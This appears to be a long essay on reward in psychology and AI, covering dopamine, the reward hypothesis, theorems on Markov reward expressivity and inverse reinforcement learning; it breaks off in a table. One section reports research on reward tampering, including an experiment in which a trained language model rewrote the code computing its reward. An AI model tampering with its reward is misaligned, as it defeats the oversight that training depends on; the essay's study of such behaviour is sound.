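
Kent Berridge argues that dopamine mainly produces "wanting", a pull towards rewards and the cues for them, and that "liking" depends on other systems, including the brain's opioids. His evidence includes the rats that lost nearly all their dopamine and still made expressions of liking. Mutant mice with unusually high dopamine also support his view. They went after a sweet reward more eagerly than normal mice, but showed no more liking when they tasted it.

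Berridge also disputes that wanting is simply a learned value. In 2013 he and Mike Robinson taught rats that when a lever appeared, they would get a squirt in the mouth of water about as salty as the Dead Sea. The rats learned to keep away from the lever. Robinson and Berridge then used drugs to give them an extreme salt hunger that they had never experienced before. When the lever next appeared, the rats rushed over and nibbled it, although they had not yet tasted the salt in their new state.

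A stored temporal-difference value can't account for this, because the lever's value was negative and no new experience had corrected it. Adding the animal's bodily state to the model could let it calculate what salt would now be worth, as planning methods do. But the rats had never found such salt pleasant, so the model would have to assign the new value without any experience of it.

Experiments on people show how much a choice can depend on learning. In 2006 Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues gave healthy volunteers either a drug that raises dopamine activity or one that blocks it, and asked them to choose repeatedly between symbols that paid money with different probabilities. Volunteers on the first drug chose the better-paying symbol more often than those on the second. The second group had probably learned less from their wins rather than cared less about money, so an observer who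 inferred preferences directly from their choices would have mistaken poor learning for a weaker preference.

Some people with Parkinson's disease take drugs that imitate dopamine. In a 2010 study of about 3,000 patients, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues found that 17 per cent of those on such drugs had a problem such as compulsive gambling, buying or eating, compared with 7 per cent of the others. The study did not assign patients to treatments at random, but doctors have often seen the behaviour fade after they reduced the dose. Someone who inferred such a patient's preferences from his betting would conclude that he valued gambling highly before the dose was reduced and less afterwards.

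## The reward hypothesis and its tests, 1998 to 2026

In 1998, engineers treated reward as a way to tell a program what to do. Richard Sutton later proposed the reward hypothesis, a more general claim that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" could be "well thought of as" maximising "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", namely reward.

*On Tasks and Rewards* (2022), a set of lecture slides, credits the wording to a 2004 web page by Sutton and a 2017 lecture by the computer scientist Michael Littman. The 2018 edition of Sutton and Barto's textbook repeats it almost word for word and credits Littman with suggesting the hypothesis.

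### Claim, definition or design rule?

The word "all" means that a single counterexample would refute the hypothesis, but a defender can always deny that the counterexample is what we mean by a goal. "Well thought of as" is weaker than "are", so someone can accept the hypothesis without believing that people have a reward signal in their heads, just as an astronomer can think of a planet as a point without believing that it has no size. "Scalar" means a single number, so friendship and income have to be measured on the same scale. "Received" suggests that the number reaches the agent from somewhere else, which describes a robot better than a person writing a novel.

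The reward hypothesis is worded as a claim about what we mean by goals, and doesn't predict what any animal will do. A claim about organisms would need evidence about how they behave, and Herrnstein and Heyman's pigeons would count against it because they came closer to matching than to maximising. If the hypothesis simply defines "goal", it can't be false, but it also isn't evidence that people have goals of that kind.

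Sutton and Barto mostly defend the reward hypothesis as a design rule. They admit that reward might seem limiting, and reply with examples of how it is useful. A designer can reward a walking robot in proportion to its forward motion. A robot that learned nothing from getting +1 for escaping a maze can instead get −1 for every step until it escapes, which encourages it to escape quickly. These examples show that reward is flexible, but they can't prove a claim about all goals.

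Whether the hypothesis is true depends largely on what counts as a goal. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022), Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that it is trivially true if a goal is a fixed policy, a rule that gives one action for each state. The designer can give +1 whenever the agent takes the prescribed action and −1 otherwise. In this sense, a woman who takes the long way home every evening maximises a reward for doing so. That reward is inferred from her behaviour and doesn't explain it, just as calling a pellet reinforcing because lever-pressing increased doesn't explain the increase.

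To avoid this, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, require a reward function to rank all policies correctly, including bad ones. Their practical reason is that a learning algorithm rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward must also favour a decent policy over a terrible one.

### Five conditions on a goal

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) ask exactly which goals the hypothesis covers. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. They prove that a Markov reward, one that depends only on the latest observation and action, can reproduce those preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. The result allows the discount rate to vary from step to step.

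The first four axioms come from the utility theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. Completeness means that for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent. Suppose a woman can't decide between becoming a nurse and becoming a cellist. If she were indifferent, an extra £500 a year for nurses should make her choose nursing, but she may well remain just as undecided. In that case, she seems to have no ranking of the two careers, at least not yet. Bowling and colleagues distinguish indifference from having no preference, and mention that Robert Aumann developed a version of utility theory without completeness in 1962.

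Transitivity means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. In 1969, Amos Tversky studied a sensible-looking rule that violates it. An employer prefers the applicant with the higher test score, but if the scores differ by five points or less, the employer prefers the one with more experience. Ann has a score of 60 and nine years' experience, Ben has 65 and six years, and Cat has 70 and three. The employer prefers Ann to Ben and Ben to Cat, but Cat to Ann. One could reply that the employer's goal is to hire the best person, and that the rule is a poor way of pursuing it.

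Independence means that a preference between two options should stay the same when each is mixed with the same third option in the same proportion. The economist Maurice Allais described the best-known violation in 1953. In one common version, people first choose between £1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of £5 million, an 89 per cent chance of £1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many take the certain million. When they then choose between an 11 per cent chance of £1 million and a 10 per cent chance of £5 million, with nothing otherwise, many of the same people take the chance of £5 million.

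No utilities fit both choices. Writing u(5) for the utility of £5 million and so on, the first choice implies that

0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0)

and the second implies the opposite. A defender of independence may call this a mistake. But a person who takes the certain million may be avoiding something real, namely the misery of ending up with nothing after turning down a fortune.

Continuity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. For example, A might be saving £10, B an ordinary day and C the death of one's child. Many parents would say that no chance of C, however small, is worth £10. Yet they drive across town to a cheaper shop with their child in the car. They may be trading off the risk, or they may not be thinking about it, and we can't tell which from their behaviour alone.

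Bowling and colleagues answer the objection that people are often irrational by distinguishing between expressing a goal and the behaviour that comes from pursuing it. This is a good answer for a designer, who can revise her goals before she writes a reward function, but it is less helpful to someone trying to infer goals from behaviour.

### The axiom about time

Preferences that satisfy the first four axioms can be represented by a utility for each whole history. The reward for a step can then be defined as the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far, but an agent would have to remember the whole history to compute that reward.

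The fifth axiom removes the need for memory. Bowling and colleagues call it temporal γ-indifference and state it in terms of preferences, but in terms of utility it amounts to

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

Here t is a single step, A and B are two possible continuations, and t·A is the step followed by A. The discount γ(t) lies between 0 and 1, so putting the same step in front of A and B can shrink the difference between them but can't reverse it.

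The usual formula for a return now follows. Let B be the empty history, whose utility is zero, and write r(t) for the utility of the step alone. Then

u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t) u(A)

which is the reward for the step plus the discounted value of what comes next.

An ordinary promise can break this axiom. Suppose Maya would rather watch football on Sunday than visit her uncle. If she promises him on Friday that she'll come, visiting him becomes the better way to spend Sunday. The promise reverses the order of the two continuations, which no γ between 0 and 1 can do. Taking turns has the same effect, since which child should have the front seat on the way home depends on who had it on the way out.

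### Odd socks

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had already found simple tasks that no Markov reward can express. They imagine that Alice has a task in mind for Bob, a learning agent, and can instruct him only by choosing rewards. One task has two states with the same two actions available in both, and Alice wants Bob to choose a different action in each state.

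Take a robot that lays out a pair of odd socks. It goes to the left drawer and then the right drawer, and takes a red or a blue sock from each. Red then blue is acceptable, and so is blue then red. At the right drawer, the robot observes only which drawer it is at. A Markov reward can give one number for each colour at each drawer, so the value of a policy is the number for the left sock plus the (possibly discounted) number for the right sock. Whatever numbers Alice chooses,

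V(red, blue) + V(blue, red) = V(red, red) + V(blue, blue)

because both sides contain the same four numbers. If the two odd pairs are both worth 10, the matching pairs add up to 20. Either they are both worth 10 as well, or one of them is worth more than 10. So the reward can't make the odd pairs better than both of the matching ones.

The difficulty comes from this particular pattern, as a slightly different task shows. If Alice accepts every pair except two blue socks, she can give 1 for each red sock and 0 for each blue one. The acceptable pairs then earn 2, 1 and 1, and the bad pair earns 0. All three acceptable pairs are better than the bad one, though she can't make them equally good without making the bad one equally good too.

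Another of their tasks is to keep moving in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction that is. If the state contains only the agent's position, the reward can't depend on which way the agent has been moving.

Abel and colleagues also describe a task that depends on what an agent would do in a state it never reaches. Two policies that differ only in that state produce the same history, so they must earn the same reward, but people do care about such differences. Someone may want to be the kind of person who would return a lost wallet, even if she never finds one. Bowling and colleagues exclude such goals by assumption, since they compare policies only by the histories they produce. They trace the odd-socks kind of task instead to a violation of the fifth axiom.

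To see how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues generated random tasks, each a set of acceptable policies, in small environments that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some tasks had no suitable reward, and the proportion without one rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. But people don't choose their goals at random, so we can't infer from these figures how many human goals reward can express.

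The same paper presents an efficient algorithm that designers can use to find a suitable reward, or learn that none exists, when the environment is known and finite. But even if a task has a suitable reward in each of two environments, there may be no single reward that works in both.

### Several goals, and risk

Skalse and Abate studied more familiar goals, in which an agent has several reward functions and a rule for ranking policies by their expected return on each. They proved that if a single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking, a weighted sum of the original rewards can too. Except in degenerate cases, then, a single Markov reward cannot express a rule that gives one aim absolute priority or one that prioritises whichever aim is doing worst.

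For example, suppose an aid worker can help either of two villages each day. Always helping the first gives the villages expected benefits of 10 and 0, always helping the second gives 0 and 10, and tossing a coin each morning gives 5 and 5. She ranks policies by the benefit to the worse-off village, so the coin is best. But a weighted sum of the benefits, with weights w_1 and w_2, gives the three policies scores of 10w_1, 10w_2 and 5w_1 + 5w_2. The third score is the average of the other two, so it can't be higher than both.

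Preferences with hard limits can also violate independence. Suppose a taxi firm wants to save its passengers as many minutes as possible, provided that the batteries on average don't lose charge. Plan A saves 1 minute and leaves the charge unchanged. Plan B saves 3 minutes but loses one unit of charge, so the firm prefers A. Plan C saves no time and gains one unit. If A and B are each mixed half and half with C, both mixtures satisfy the limit. The mixture with B saves 1.5 minutes and the one with A saves 0.5, so the firm now prefers the mixture with B, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give an example of this kind and show that such limits can also violate continuity.

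A cautious agent may prefer a guaranteed return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists usually represent this caution by applying a curved function to the total, so that each further gain counts for less. Skalse and Abate proved that, if the discount rate is at least 0.5, no other Markov reward can have a return equal to such a function of the original return for every conceivable sequence of states and actions. A new reward can only rescale the original return or add a constant to it.

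The cautious choice often depends on what has already happened. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. If it always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it chooses the opposite of what it received, its total is always 1. An agent that maximises the mean minus more than twice the variance should choose the opposite, but it can do so only if it remembers the first reward.

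Other goals concern what remains possible. Skalse and Abate call these modal tasks, and give the example of an instruction to always be *able* to return to the starting state. This goal depends on what could happen, but a reward function scores only what does happen. A person may similarly want to be free to leave a job, even if she never leaves it. If the environment is known, a designer could list the states from which return is possible and penalise all the others. But no single reward function works in every environment, unless the task can be restated in terms of what does happen. This matters because a designer usually wants an agent that can cope with environments she doesn't know in detail.

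*The Reward Hypothesis is False* is an abstract on the same three kinds of task. Its title is too strong unless "scalar signal" means a Markov reward over a state fixed in advance, which Sutton's sentence does not specify.

### The richer-state reply

The obvious reply is to add more information to the state. If the robot remembers the colour of the first sock, Alice can reward it for picking the other colour. The state for Maya's Sunday can include whether she owes her uncle a visit, and a cautious agent's state can include a running total. Sutton and Barto's definition of a Markov state already requires the state to include any history that affects the rewards.

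Learning from rewards that depend on the whole history requires more memory and experience. If 20 past events may matter and each either happened or didn't, there are 2²⁰, or more than a million, possible records, and the agent will never encounter most of them. Abel and colleagues therefore doubt that such rewards are a reasonable target for learning. A designer who sees more than the agent does can remember the history for it. Bowling and colleagues also analyse this arrangement. But if the agent can't see what the reward depends on, the same act will sometimes earn a reward and sometimes not, for no reason the agent can discover.

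Memory of past events also can't repair every violation of the axioms. To make the choices in Allais's example consistent with them, we would have to count "nothing, after refusing a certain million" as a different outcome from "nothing". The nurse and the cellist would still be unranked no matter how much we added to the state. And if any difference can go into the description of an outcome, almost any pattern of choices will satisfy the axioms, so saying that a person maximises reward will rule out almost nothing.

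An engineer doesn't have to use a single reward either. Skalse and Abate cite algorithms built for strict priorities, constraints and risk. They also point out that most methods for learning a reward from data assume that it is scalar and Markov, so these methods will misdescribe anyone whose goals don't fit that form.

### Is reward enough?

*Reward is enough* (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton, proposed the different and bolder idea that the general aim of maximising reward is enough to produce most if not all of the abilities that researchers study in natural and artificial intelligence. To get as much food as possible, for example, a squirrel needs to perceive nuts, remember where it buried them and deal with other squirrels. Researchers have often instead explained each ability by its own goal, such as recognising objects for perception or parsing sentences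 for language.

Either this hypothesis or the reward hypothesis could be true without the other. A goal might be expressible as reward but do little to help an agent learn to think, and an agent could become highly intelligent by maximising reward even if some goals can't be expressed as reward.

Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021). They quote the earlier paper's statement that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and "risk-seeking or risk-averse utilities". The claim about weighted combinations agrees with Skalse and Abate's later theorem, but the claim about risk is true only if the state records enough of the past. Vamplew and colleagues think that intelligent agents need several separate rewards, partly for a practical reason. An agent that has learned about speed and safety separately can adjust when their importance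 changes, but one that has learned only a fixed mixture may have to start again. They also think that a single reward makes unsafe behaviour more likely. Silver and his co-authors knew of methods with several objectives, but regarded them as solutions to special cases.

Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, denies that reward maximisation explains knowledge, language or imitation, and traces the idea to radical behaviourism and to *Homo economicus*, the self-interested maximiser of economic theory. The link to *Homo economicus* is convincing, but the link to behaviourism is only partly so. Skinner also wanted to explain very different abilities by one general process, but in his account animals repeat what has worked, and he never assumed that they maximise total reward.

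A more serious problem for *Reward is enough* is that it sets no limit on how much experience an agent would need or how rich its world must be. Natural selection was enough to produce human language, but it would be an impractical way to build a translator. Large language models first learned language by predicting text written by people, so maximising reward isn't necessary for that ability. It could still be sufficient, but there is one less reason to think that reward must be the explanation.

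### Does a trained agent want reward?

All this leaves open what an agent trained on reward will end up pursuing. In 2022 the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in his essay "Reward is not the optimization target" that we shouldn't expect such an agent to pursue reward.

A program can learn from reward without choosing actions by predicting how much reward they will bring. In a simple case, it chooses between two actions, each with a preference score of 0 and therefore a probability of 0.5 under the softmax rule. It picks the first and gets a reward of 1, when the average so far was 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the learning rule adds 0.1 × 1 × 0.5, or 0.05, to the first score and subtracts 0.05 from the second. This raises the probability of the first action to about 0.525. The program keeps an average of past rewards only to compare each new reward with it.

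Turner thinks training often works like this on a larger scale, with reward strengthening whatever computations led to it. If a robot is rewarded for picking up litter and never presses the button that delivers the reward, training strengthens litter-picking and not button-pressing. A clever robot might later predict that pressing the button would bring a lot of reward and still not try to press it, just as a person may avoid heroin because they know it would be intensely rewarding.

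In an experiment published in 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which it got a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. It still played competently, but it was pursuing something that had only coincided with reward during training. The experiment shows that a trained agent may not seek what its designer rewarded, but it doesn't rule out that some agents will seek reward.

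One reply is that some agents seek reward by construction. They predict the reward of each possible course of action and choose the one with the highest prediction, so they represent reward and aim at it. Another reply is that researchers choose a reward that describes what they want, then choose an algorithm that maximises it, and would look for another algorithm if it didn't. Watkins and Dayan proved that this can succeed completely for Q-learning in a finite world. But their proof assumes that the agent tries every action infinitely often, including pressing the button, which Turner's robot doesn't do.

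An agent could also learn to care about reward because doing so leads to higher reward in training. In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model on a series of tasks it could cheat at, then gave it access to the code that computed its reward. The model rewrote the code in 45 of 32,768 trials, while a model without that training never did so in 100,000. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that trained systems don't pursue reward, although the behaviour was rare and the experimenters had designed the training to encourage cheating.

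The dispute resembles an older one about rats. Thorndike held that satisfaction stamped in a response without becoming part of what the animal learned, which is close to Turner's view. Adams and Dickinson's rats seem to have pressed the lever to get the pellets, though heavily trained rats did not. Whether an artificial agent aims at its reward may likewise depend on the algorithm and the training.

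### Adaptation and experience

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, list the reward hypothesis among three assumptions that they think have shaped the field too much. The other two are modelling environments instead of agents, and treating learning as finding the solution to a task, after which the agent can stop. They would rather treat learning as continual adaptation. They accept the use of reward, but want researchers to recognise that using it excludes goals that can't be compared or measured on one scale. They also note that the hypothesis was meant to organise our thinking about goals, as expected utility theory had done before it. On that reading, a few counterexamples are less damaging, since a way of organising thought can be useful without covering every case.

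*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) agrees that learning is adaptation, but criticises the proposal for making no use of the long study of evolutionary algorithms. Researchers usually think of evolution as happening across generations and reinforcement learning as happening within one lifetime. The paper tries to join the two, and draws on theories of the origin of life to explain what makes something an agent. Skinner and his successors also compared learning with natural selection, but they took the animal as given. The proposal changes the framework but does not overturn any of the theorems about which goals a reward can express.

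In "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025), Silver and Sutton argue that AI systems have learned most of what they can from human writing and should now learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions, over long periods. Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel the same year that reinforcement learning is about understanding the world, while language models are about imitating people.

Silver and Sutton want rewards to come from measurable events, such as a person's heart rate, an exam result or the level of carbon dioxide. They object to rewarding a system according to what a human judge expects its answer to achieve, because the system then can't discover good ideas that the judge fails to appreciate. For example, a person's report of whether a cake was good after eating it is better evidence than her opinion of the recipe.

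Someone still has to decide which measurements matter and how to combine them. Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that turns the agent's interactions with the user and the world into a single reward, and that adjusts when the user is dissatisfied. If a user wants to get fit and enjoy her evenings, the network has to estimate how much of one she would give up for the other, even though she may not have decided that herself.

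## Inferring a person's reward from behaviour, 1998 to 2020

A network that turns a user's reactions into a reward has to estimate what she wants, because she has no written reward function. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed the general problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). Reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that maximises a given reward, and Russell proposed inferring the reward from the behaviour instead.

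Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), restate Russell's 1998 definition of the problem. An observer must determine the reward function that an agent is optimising from measurements of the agent's behaviour over time in various circumstances, measurements of what it could sense, and a model of its environment. The definition assumes that the agent is optimising a reward function.

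One motive for inferring reward from behaviour came from biology. In models of foraging bees, a flower's reward had depended only on its nectar, but a bee may also care about distance, wind and predators. Biologists can't know in advance how a bee weighs these factors, so they have to estimate the weights from its behaviour. The other motive came from engineering, where people who can do a task well often can't write down a reward for it.

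Skinner also watched animals to find out what they work for, but he ran experiments, whereas an observer who uses IRL usually changes nothing. She watches behaviour that has already settled and asks which reward function it would be optimal for. *Optimality-based reward learning with applications to toxicology* (2024) applies this approach to Skinner's kind of experiment. It infers rewards for mice that press levers for food on fixed-interval schedules, some of them after exposure to a toxicant. Skinner would have looked for the explanation in the schedule and the pellets, not in a reward function belonging to the mouse.

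Economists had a similar idea earlier. In 1987 John Rust used about ten years of records from a bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, to infer how its maintenance superintendent, Harold Zurcher, weighed the cost of a new engine against the cost of running an old one. Rust combined Bellman's dynamic programming with McFadden's Gumbel errors. *The Econometrics of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (O'Briant, 2024) connects Rust's method with the early algorithms from computer science.

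### A reward of zero explains anything

Andrew Ng and Russell gave the first algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They began with the easiest case, in which the observer knows what the agent does in every state, the agent behaves perfectly and the reward depends only on the state. Call the agent's chosen action in each state action 1. Its behaviour is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

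(P_1 − P_a)(I − γP_1)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R is the list of rewards for the states, P_1 and P_a are the tables of transition probabilities under the two actions, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_1)⁻¹R lists the value of each state if the agent keeps acting as it does. So the condition means that no other action would lead, on average, to states of higher value.

If every reward is zero, the left side is zero and the condition holds, whatever the agent does.

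Many other rewards satisfy it. Suppose a cat can be in the kitchen or the study, and at each step it can stay put or change rooms. It always goes to the kitchen and stays there. If the rewards for the two rooms are k and s, the kitchen is worth k/(1 − γ) and the study is worth s + γk/(1 − γ). The kitchen is worth at least as much as the study exactly when k ≥ s. The rewards could therefore be 1 and 0, or 100 and −5, or 0 and 0. With both at zero, staying in the study for ever would be just as good, so those rewards are compatible with what the cat did but don't predict it.

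Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that makes the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin, with a limit on the size of the rewards. If rewards must lie between −1 and +1, the kitchen gets +1 and the study gets −1. This makes the cat appear to dislike the study, though it was only observed going to the kitchen.

The ambiguity grows if the reward can also depend on where an action leads. In 1999 Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell proved that attaching any number Φ to each state, and adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor, never changes which behaviour is best. Suppose two hikers end the day back at the car park and neither discounts later rewards. One cares only about reaching the summit. The other also enjoys every metre he climbs and equally dislikes every metre he descends. Over a round trip the ups and downs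 cancel, so both hikers rank all routes in the same order. We can't tell them apart from a record of their routes, even though their rewards differ along the way.

### Copying a driver

One response was to stop trying to find the true reward. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) wanted a program to learn from an expert's demonstration. They said they could drive competently but could not specify a reward function for driving well, because it would need exact weights for following distance, speed, lane changes and so on.

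Abbeel and Ng (2004) assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of features the learning program already knows, such as whether the car has just hit something or which lane it is in. The expected return of a policy π is then w · μ(π), where w is the list of weights and μ(π) is the list of expected discounted totals for each feature. If the program's totals are within a distance ε of the expert's, and w has length at most 1, their expected returns differ by at most ε. The program can therefore earn nearly as much of the expert's reward as the expert does, without knowing the weights.

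The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. It finds weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest possible margin, then uses reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights. It repeats these two steps until the margin is small. The designer can then look at the policies and pick one, or have the program choose among them at random with suitable probabilities.

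Abbeel and Ng tested this in a driving simulator. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm learned to imitate them all. In the "nasty" style, the driver tried to hit as many cars as possible, and the algorithm gave collisions a positive weight of 0.234. In another style, the driver kept to the middle lane and ignored the other cars. The algorithm gave that lane a weight of 0.81 and collisions a very slightly positive weight of 0.009, although the driver was not trying to hit anything.

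The paper offers no guarantee about the weights, and one should not read them as the driver's desires, since the researcher in the simulator was presumably playing a part. A footnote suggests that the "true" reward people maximise when driving is perhaps their "personal happiness". This is a large claim about people, but the method doesn't need it.

A program can also match the expert's totals without behaving like the expert. Discounting aside, a driver who spends half of each trip in each of two lanes has the same totals as a program that tosses a coin before each trip to choose a lane and stays in it.

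### Fallible experts

Ramachandran and Amir kept the aim of finding the reward but replaced the single answer with a probability for each possible reward function. They start with a prior, the probabilities before seeing any behaviour, and update it by Bayes' rule. For this they need to know how likely each action would be under a given reward R, and they assume the softmax rule:

P(a | s, R) = exp(βQ*(s, a, R)) / Σ_b exp(βQ*(s, b, R))

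Q* is the return from taking the action and behaving perfectly from then on. The paper writes β as α and describes it as the observer's confidence in the expert's ability to choose well. This differs from its meaning in McFadden's theory, where it reflected how much the researcher had left out.

When several rewards fit the behaviour equally well, the prior determines which is most probable. If the observer expects most states to have rewards near zero, and the expert is perfect and fully observed, the most probable reward is the one that Ng and Russell's algorithm selects. Their rule for choosing among rewards therefore amounts to assuming that most states have rewards near zero.

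Ramachandran and Amir explicitly assume that the expert is trying to maximise his total reward rather than experimenting, and that his policy stays the same over time. Thorndike's cats, which were still learning to escape, break both assumptions. An observer who applied the model to a cat's first trial might conclude that the cat liked clawing at the bars. The paper mentions models of animal and human learning as a possible use, but its assumptions fit an animal that has finished learning.

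In the experiments, the experts were programs acting in randomly generated worlds with 10 to 1,000 states. One had almost learned the best policy, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method recovered rewards much closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's method did. The researchers could measure this because they had chosen the true rewards themselves, but nobody can run the same check on a person.

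### Twenty-five taxi drivers

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, returned to matching features but asked which of the many matching patterns of behaviour to choose. They applied the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the probabilities that match the data and are otherwise as spread out as possible. If P(ζ) is the probability of a path ζ and f_ζ lists its features, they maximise

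−Σ P(ζ) ln P(ζ)

while requiring that the average features equal those in the data and that the probabilities add up to 1. Attaching a multiplier to each requirement and setting the derivative to zero makes ln P(ζ) equal to θ · f_ζ plus a constant, so

P(ζ) = exp(θ · f_ζ) / Z

The multipliers θ serve as the reward weights, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the softmax rule again, applied here to whole paths. The modeller's reason for using it is to avoid assuming any preference that the data don't require.

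Applying softmax to whole paths instead of single actions changes the predictions. Suppose three equally good paths lead from A to B, and the first junction offers a choice between path 3 and a road that later forks into paths 1 and 2. Ziebart and colleagues give each path a probability of one third. A model that applies softmax at each junction gives path 3 a half and the others a quarter each. Ziebart and colleagues regard these unequal probabilities as a fault, because they think equally good plans should be equally likely. But if paths 1 and 2 differ only in which side of a small park they pass, the unequal probabilities seem quite sensible, for the same reason that painting some buses blue should not make fewer people drive.

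Their data came from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered over 100,000 miles in twelve weeks. The researchers modelled the road network as an MDP with more than 300,000 states, one for each stretch of road, and described routes by 22 features, such as miles of each type of road and the number of hard left turns. They fitted a single set of weights to all the drivers and tested it on 7,403 trips they had set aside, giving the model each trip's start and destination.

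On average, the model's predicted route shared 79 per cent of its distance with the real one, compared with 72 per cent for the fastest route. The model got at least nine tenths of the route right on 53 per cent of trips, against 43 per cent for the fastest route and 50 per cent for a model that applied softmax at each junction. The inferred reward therefore predicted routes better than assuming that drivers take the fastest one, but it still got more than a tenth of the route wrong on nearly half of the trips. The researchers had also discarded about 30 per cent of all trips as too short, too noisy or too cyclic. Some of these may have had a purpose that the model doesn't describe, such as circling the block to look for passengers.

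In a companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart and colleagues say that they model the "underlying reasons" for people's actions. In their tests, the weights helped to predict drivers' routes, but different reasons could produce the same weight. A driver might avoid a road because it is slow, because he was once fined there or because other drivers avoid it.

It is also unclear what the noise represents. *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility* (2021) shows that the maximum entropy model is a special case of one in which every driver follows a perfect policy. In that model, the choices look random only because the observer can't see everything that matters to the driver, as with McFadden's traveller and her bad knee. The difference matters in practice, because a navigation program that steers a driver away from an unusual route may help if the route is an error, but makes the trip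 worse if the driver had a reason the program couldn't detect.

### How people read each other

Meanwhile, cognitive scientists were using the same mathematics to describe the observer. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed that people work out each other's goals by inverting a model of planning. On this account, the observer assumes that each step carries a penalty and that the agent, choosing with softmax noise, tends to take steps that lead to its goal with a low total penalty. The observer then uses Bayes' rule to infer the goal from the steps.

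In the experiments, people watched a dot move through a simple maze with three marked goals and an obstacle. The film stopped at various points, and people rated how likely each goal was. If the dot went the long way round the obstacle when it could have reached a goal through a gap, for instance, the ratings for that goal should fall.

The best version of the model, in which the dot could change its goal on the way, matched the average ratings closely, with a correlation above 0.9 in the first experiment. A version with one fixed goal did worse because it kept giving weight to early evidence after the dot had turned round, while people quickly changed their minds. In a later experiment, where the dot repeatedly made a detour through the same place, a version with subgoals did best.

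These results are good evidence about how people interpret simple movements, and Baker and colleagues limit their conclusion to such simplified displays. The results are not evidence that people act as slightly careless planners, since someone could interpret every passer-by that way and be wrong about many of them. The expectation seems to develop early, as Liu and Spelke (2016) reported that six-month-old infants expect agents to minimise the effort of their actions.

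The cognitive scientists also allowed the goal to change, whereas most work on IRL held the reward fixed. The versions that best fitted people's judgements were therefore more flexible than the usual model of the person in IRL.

### The woman and the bakery, in numbers

The woman who bought a pastry on seven evenings out of ten now gets a reward function. Let d be the reward for buying minus the reward for walking past. The softmax rule gives

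0.7 / 0.3 = exp(βd), so d = ln(7/3) / β

If β is 1, d is 0.85, and if β is 0.25, d is 3.39. The same ten evenings therefore fit either a fairly careful chooser who mildly prefers pastry or a careless one who prefers it four times as strongly. More evenings would not distinguish the two, because only the product βd can be estimated from purchases alone.

A change of price would separate β from d. Suppose the pastry goes up by £1 and she then buys it half the time. At the new price βd is zero, so the extra £1 cancels the whole difference. Buying was therefore worth £1 more to her than not buying at the old price, and β is 0.85 per pound. Ziebart and colleagues fixed their scale in a similar way, by converting the taxi drivers' costs into seconds of motorway driving.

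Ten evenings are also not much evidence. Following Ramachandran and Amir, suppose that d is 1, 0 or −1, each equally likely beforehand, and that β is 1. After seven purchases in ten, the probability is about 68 per cent that d is 1, 31 per cent that it is 0, meaning she has no preference, and 1 per cent that it is −1.

Then she starts taking the longer way home. Suppose the extra distance lowers her reward by 1 on the same scale and β is 1. The short route gives her an expected reward of 0.85, since she can buy the pastry, and the long route gives her −1. The model predicts she will take the long route with probability 1/(1 + exp(1.85)), or 14 per cent. If she does so once, the observer can attribute it to noise.

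If she takes it on nine of the next ten evenings, noise is a very poor explanation, since the chance of noise producing that result is about one in seven million. The observer has to change the reward function, most obviously by supposing that she enjoys the walk. For her to take it nine evenings in ten, the walk must be worth about 4.0 to her, nearly five times as much as the pastry.

The model can't easily account for the explanation most people would think of first, that she is avoiding temptation, because in the model an extra option can't make her worse off. If she would rather not have a pastry, she can take the short route and walk past the shop, and she would then have bought one on fewer than half of the evenings. Richer models can describe someone who expects to choose badly, but they need further assumptions about how she chooses.

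### What the model assumes about her

Most of these assumptions were in place before anybody inferred rewards from behaviour. Skinner died in 1990, so the last column is a guess based on what he wrote about other things.

| Assumption about the person | Main source | Would Skinner have accepted it? |
|---|---|---|
| One number measures everything she cares about | Choice theory and optimal control | No. He explained conflicts by several consequences of one act, without a common scale |
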